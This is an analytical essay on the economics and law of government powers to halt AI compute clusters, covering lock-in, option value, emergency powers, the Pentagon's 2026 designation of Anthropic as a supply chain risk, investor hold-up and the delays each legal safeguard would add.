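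W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) explains how early choices can settle the outcome for everyone who chooses later. In Arthur's model, people choose one after another between two technologies, and each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose that design A is a cluster without a remote stop and design B has one. Some developers prefer A, and others prefer B by an amount g. Each earlier adopter makes a design worth r more to the next developer, because suppliers, engineers and software are ready for it. If n_A developers have chosen A and n_B have chosen B, even a developer who prefers B will choose A once

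r × (n_A − n_B) > g

With g = 6 and r = 0.5, this happens when A leads by 13. If developers of both kinds arrive in random order, the lead drifts up and down until one design is far enough ahead, and from then on everybody chooses it, even if it serves everyone worse than the other would.

A regulator that wants B can shift the outcome toward it at the start with one or two orders. If A already leads by 40, a developer who prefers B still gains 0.5 × 40 − 6 = 14 by choosing A, so the regulator would have to offer each such developer at least 14 to choose B.

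The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck like this. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they argue that the owner of a better technology can profit by subsidising its first users, so mistakes that people could have recognised and corrected should be rare. AI hardware offers some support for this view, since the largest clusters already run on different companies' chips. But the argument depends on someone profiting from the better design. Most of the benefit of a remote stop goes to the public, so no supplier has much reason to pay developers to adopt one.

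### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered projects that permanently destroy a natural area. They showed that if people will know more about the consequences later, even a risk-neutral decision-maker should approve such a project today only if its expected gains exceed its expected losses by some margin. That margin reflects the option value of waiting.

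A simple example applies this to a cluster. Suppose that AI proves safe with probability 0.7, in which case building now pays 10. If AI proves dangerous, building now loses 30 if nobody can stop the cluster and 5 if somebody can. Let q be the chance that a stop works. Building now is then worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × [5q + 30(1 − q)] = −2 + 7.5q

A government that waits gets a payoff of 7 if AI proves safe, because the benefits arrive late. It gets 0 if AI proves dangerous, because it then refuses the cluster. With a 0.7 probability that AI proves safe, the expected value of waiting is 0.7 × 7 = 4.9.

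If the government had to choose between building now and never building, building would be worthwhile once q passed 0.27. But the government can also wait, and building now is as good as waiting only when q reaches 0.92. If q is between those two figures, a government that ignores the option to wait will build too early.

Rivals change the answer. If they take so much of the benefit in the meantime that waiting pays only 3 when AI proves safe, waiting is worth 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 0.55. The chance that AI is safe matters even more:

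| Chance that AI proves safe | q needed if waiting pays 7 | q needed if waiting pays 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Even a perfect stop is not enough | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | None, since building now is better even without a stop |

Two governments with the same technology and the same rivals could therefore make opposite decisions, and each could be correct given its own estimate of the danger. They cannot use option value to determine whose estimate is right.

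The figure of 4.9 also assumes that a government that waits will find out whether AI is safe. Opponents of delay argue that we learn about AI mainly by building it. If they are right, waiting could be worth nothing. With q at 0.5, building now is worth 1.75. Building later with the same uncertainty would be worth 0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 17.5 = −0.35, so a government that had waited and learned nothing would not build. Some learning, such as safety research on existing models, does not need new clusters, and Anthropic says its six-week delay is partly for such research. But a delay is hard to defend on grounds of option value if nobody has planned what to learn from it.

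In practice, q may well exceed 0.92 for an order to a cooperative developer that keeps its weights on its own servers, since Anthropic obeyed one within five hours in June. It almost certainly does not exceed 0.92 for a power cut to a site with generators, and no stop at a single site works once somebody has copied the weights elsewhere. In the example, each increase of 0.1 in q adds 0.75 to the value of building now, so people who want AI soon have a reason to want a reliable way of stopping it.

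### Moving abroad and needing fewer chips

Limits at home reduce danger less if developers respond by building abroad. Suppose a rule halves the danger from every cluster it covers, but 40% of the work moves to countries without the rule. The total danger then falls by 30% instead of 50%. If the clusters abroad are twice as dangerous as the ones they replace, perhaps because nobody inspects them, the total rises by 10%.

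Export controls restrict where developers can send chips. But developers can threaten to build elsewhere most credibly before construction starts, so acting early makes relocation a bigger problem. This objection applies least to early limits that cost developers little or that several countries adopt together.

Better algorithms pose a different problem, because they reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute halved every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,100 in five years, and a rule for large clusters would no longer cover it. This is a good reason not to build permanent institutions around compute, but also a reason to act soon, because control over clusters is most useful while dangerous models still need large ones.

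### Powers that outlast their emergencies

The case against new stopping powers has three premises:

1. Governments seldom give up powers they gain in a crisis.
2. Officials use those powers for purposes other than the original one.
3. Investors who expect this build less, or build elsewhere.

People who accept all three may conclude that legislators should not create a power to stop AI, even to meet a real danger.

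In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the US government grew during each major crisis of the twentieth century and shrank afterwards, but not to its earlier size. New agencies, precedents and public expectations of government survived. In March 1933, for example, President Roosevelt closed the country's banks under a 1917 law on trading with wartime enemies.

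The record of declared emergencies supports Higgs. A Senate committee found in 1973 that the United States had been in a state of emergency continuously since 1933. Congress then passed the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have found renewal easy. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was among more than 40 still in force more than 45 years later. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as President Trump did in 2019 when Congress voted to end his emergency at the southern border.

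When the main export control statute lapsed in August 2001, President George W. Bush declared an emergency to keep the rules in force. The controls depended on that emergency until Congress passed a permanent replacement in 2018.

Some powers do end, however. The president's power to requisition property under the Defense Production Act lapsed in 1953, and in 2023 Congress and President Biden ended the Covid emergency. Many surviving emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions that Congress supports, so their persistence doesn't prove abuse. The requisition power would have survived only if Congress had voted to extend it, whereas a president can renew an emergency by signing a notice. Higgs's argument is therefore stronger against powers that their holders can renew than against powers that someone else must renew.

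Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who thinks the government is very unlikely to stop a cyber intrusion with such a law and far more likely to misuse it. Thierer also expects a "false baseline of safety", with developers meeting the legal requirement instead of competing to exceed it. The article also describes a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly because critics worried about free speech and a single point of failure.

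The worry about a false baseline seems weak for this kind of rule, because developers who must keep an off-switch can still compete on safety in many other ways. The worry about misuse is stronger, but it also applies to existing laws. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that the June order against Anthropic's models was, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Officials had no law written for this purpose, so they used one written for something else. Refusing to create a stopping power may therefore leave the government with improvised powers that have fewer limits.

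### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over Claude shows how far officials can stretch an existing law. It began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

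That afternoon, about 90 minutes after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on 3 March under two procurement laws, from 2010 and 2018, that let officials exclude suppliers whose products might endanger government systems. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, winning in California in August and losing in Washington in September.

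The Pentagon's best argument is that a military must be able to choose its suppliers, which even the California judge accepted. The Pentagon feared that Claude might refuse a task during an operation and that people might die as a result. It could point to a health agency where Claude had refused some requests, and it said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical tool creates uncertainty for the military.

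The appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two to one. That law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" that the company's intentions were noble, but the judges thought the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that they resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

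Anthropic argues that the government was punishing it for criticising the Pentagon in public, and in the California case Judge Rita Lin agreed. She found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo that an official wrote after the announcements. The memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, but the company had no way to reach the model once the Pentagon had installed it. Officials had also behaved as if they did not believe in the danger. Days before calling Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had threatened to treat it as essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, the official who wrote the memo emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal.

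In Washington, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying that the 2018 law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the 2010 law, which requires an "adversary". The courts disagree about free speech. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions, while the Washington majority saw no causal connection and blamed the failed contract talks. The contract dispute is enough to explain why the Pentagon wanted Claude out of its own work, which is the exclusion the Washington court upheld. But it does not explain the attempt to bar every military contractor from any dealings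 with Anthropic, which Lin found the 2010 law did not authorise. Her explanation of that broader ban fits the record better.

In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

Congress had put safeguards in both laws, but they did little to slow the designation. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) notes that the 2018 law normally gives a supplier 30 days' notice and a chance to respond. Hegseth declared the matter urgent and skipped the notice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the Washington court excused this partly because war with Iran began within days. Yet the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove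 Claude. This may only show that software is hard to replace during a war, but it weakens the case for skipping a 30-day notice.

The 2010 law required a written finding that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Hegseth made the finding, but Lin found nothing in the record about which alternatives anyone had considered. A requirement like this does little to restrain officials if they can meet it by repeating the statute's words.

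Using two laws also protected the designation from a defeat in court, because the government "only had to win once", as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer put it. After Lin's ruling, an under secretary said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

Seventeen former national security officials also warned the Washington court that developers will avoid setting safety limits on their products if any limit the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. This effect could make AI less safe, even though officials defend the designation power on safety grounds.

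The case is imperfect evidence about stopping powers, because the designation restricted who could buy from Anthropic but did not halt any training run or close a cluster. Still, it supports the premise that officials will stretch a power to new purposes, and it suggests that they will do so through an exception for urgent cases.

### What investors have to fear

Once a company has built something costly and hard to move, others can demand better terms from it, a problem economists call "hold-up". In the earlier example of a gigawatt cluster, a government could demand concessions worth up to $1.2 billion a month before construction, and nearly $2 billion a month once the cluster was running, without ending the project. A developer that expects such demands may decide not to build.

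Governments rarely demand so much, but the promises that Anthropic made in June to get its models back are a smaller example.

Even without such demands, stops make clusters less profitable. If a developer expects the cluster to be idle for a share x of its life, the earlier condition for building (R > F + V, where only the costs V end when the cluster stops) becomes

(1 − x) × (R − V) > F

At the example's costs, a developer expecting revenue of $2 billion a month would still build the cluster if it expected it to be idle up to 60% of the time. If revenue were $1 billion a month, which may be closer to the average as the chips age, the limit would be about 21%. Lenders may be deterred sooner, since they share the losses from a stop but not the profits. If they charged 10% interest instead of 8%, a $38 billion cluster would cost another $63 million a month and need about 8% more revenue to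 break even. Fear of stops would therefore end the least profitable projects well before it affected the most profitable ones.

The designation did cause alarm. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about it, and the company feared losing "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. TechNet and other trade associations warned that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether supplying the government was worth the risk. *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres* (Hogg, 2026) extended the concern to Canada, describing Washington's off-switch as an investment risk for provinces that were betting on data centres.

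Investors nevertheless bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, the most ever raised in an initial public offering, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. By then, the Washington court had upheld one designation and the government had suspended two of the company's models. The offering is strong evidence that stopping powers do not scare investors away from a leading developer. It is weaker evidence about smaller companies or clusters that barely make a profit. The evidence is also limited because a court order had already blocked the widest part of the ban.

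Part of the fear may also come from not knowing what officials will do. A developer can plan for a 14-day stop after a failed safety test, and a lender can estimate its cost, but neither can plan for an announcement on social media that cites no law. A clear statute might therefore reassure investors more than no statute, provided officials could not ignore its limits.

### What each safeguard costs in speed

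Supporters of stopping powers usually reply to these objections by proposing limits on them. Some of those limits would delay a first emergency stop, and others would not:

| Safeguard | Delay before the first stop | Cost later |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | None | A justified stop may lapse |
| Court review after the stop | None | Officials must prepare evidence while handling the emergency |
| Court approval before the stop | Hours or days | Little |
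| Several keyholders | Minutes to days | Disagreement can block a renewal |
| Published triggers | The time needed to show that a trigger has occurred | Legislators must keep the list up to date |
| Compensation | None in law, but officials may hesitate | Taxpayers pay |

An expiry date works only if the official who ordered the stop cannot also renew it, as the record of national emergencies shows. In 2019 Senator Mike Lee proposed ending most new emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them. The same approach could let one official stop a cluster but require someone else to extend the order.

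Very short orders can cause a justified stop to end too early. Suppose a danger lasts six months and an outside body has a 95% chance of approving each justified renewal. If each order lasts 14 days, the stop needs 12 renewals and has only a 54% chance of lasting the full six months. With 60-day orders, it needs two renewals and the chance rises to 90%. A sensible rule might make the first order short, when officials know least, and allow longer ones after a review.

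Courts can act quickly but often don't. In California, Judge Lin suspended the designation 17 days after Anthropic sued. In Washington, the judges took 30 days to refuse a suspension and 200 days to decide the case, even on an expedited schedule, according to the dates in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A 14-day stop would have ended before either court acted.

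US surveillance law lets officials act faster. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise a wiretap on a suspected foreign agent immediately, but must apply to a court within seven days. A similar rule for clusters would not delay the first stop, but it would not make judges more willing to overrule officials. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Washington court accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" when it refused to suspend the designation. The court gave more weight to leaving the military's wartime decisions alone.

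Judges don't always defer. On 4 December, more than 18 months after the Energy Department issued an emergency order for a Michigan coal plant, the same court refused to reconsider its ruling against the order (Goldberg, 2026, *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*).

Requiring several officials to agree to a stop need not cause much delay, provided the rule doesn't require all of them. If each of three officials has an independent 80% chance of answering and agreeing within an hour, all three will do so 51% of the time, but at least two will 90% of the time. Unlike the chip licences that need several signatures, a statute can also set a different number for restarting, so that two officials must agree to a stop but one can end it. This protects the operator, but it also means that a rival or lobbyist needs to persuade only one official to end a stop.

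The officials also have to be independent of each other. Two senior Pentagon officials formally recommended Anthropic's designation, but they work for Hegseth, and he had already announced it. A second signature from a judge, or from a regulator the first official cannot fire, would be a better check.

When triggers are published, developers know what to avoid and courts can check an order against them. Triggers can cause delay if nobody collects the evidence in advance, but regular tests during training would avoid most of that delay.

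Drafting the triggers is harder. Narrow triggers may require officials to wait for harm, as some in the AI Kill Switch Act would, while a broad word such as "manipulate" can cover an ordinary safety feature. Collingridge's dilemma applies here too, because legislators have to choose the triggers before they know which dangers matter. They could set an end date for the list itself, which would force them to review it.

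Compensation reduces the fear of hold-up without delaying an order. On the earlier figures, covering the continuing costs of an idle gigawatt cluster for 14 days would take about $350 million, so an agency with a $1 billion fund could stop one such cluster for about 40 days. The expense would discourage frivolous stops, but it might also make officials hesitate when the danger was real. Paying from a central fund instead of the agency's own budget would weaken both effects.

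Developers would also have less reason to avoid risky projects if taxpayers compensated them in full for every stop. In 1984 the economists Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro showed a similar effect with land, where owners who expect full payment build too much on property that the government may later take. Paying only when a review finds that the developer had followed the rules and the danger was not real would keep most of the incentive to be careful. It would also give the agency a reason to avoid admitting a mistake, so someone outside the agency should do the review.

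An official could avoid these safeguards by using an older law. A new stopping law would therefore have to state that officials can no longer use export controls, procurement rules or other emergency powers to stop AI systems. Officials would resist giving up those powers, and Congress might have to let them order an initial stop more quickly in exchange.
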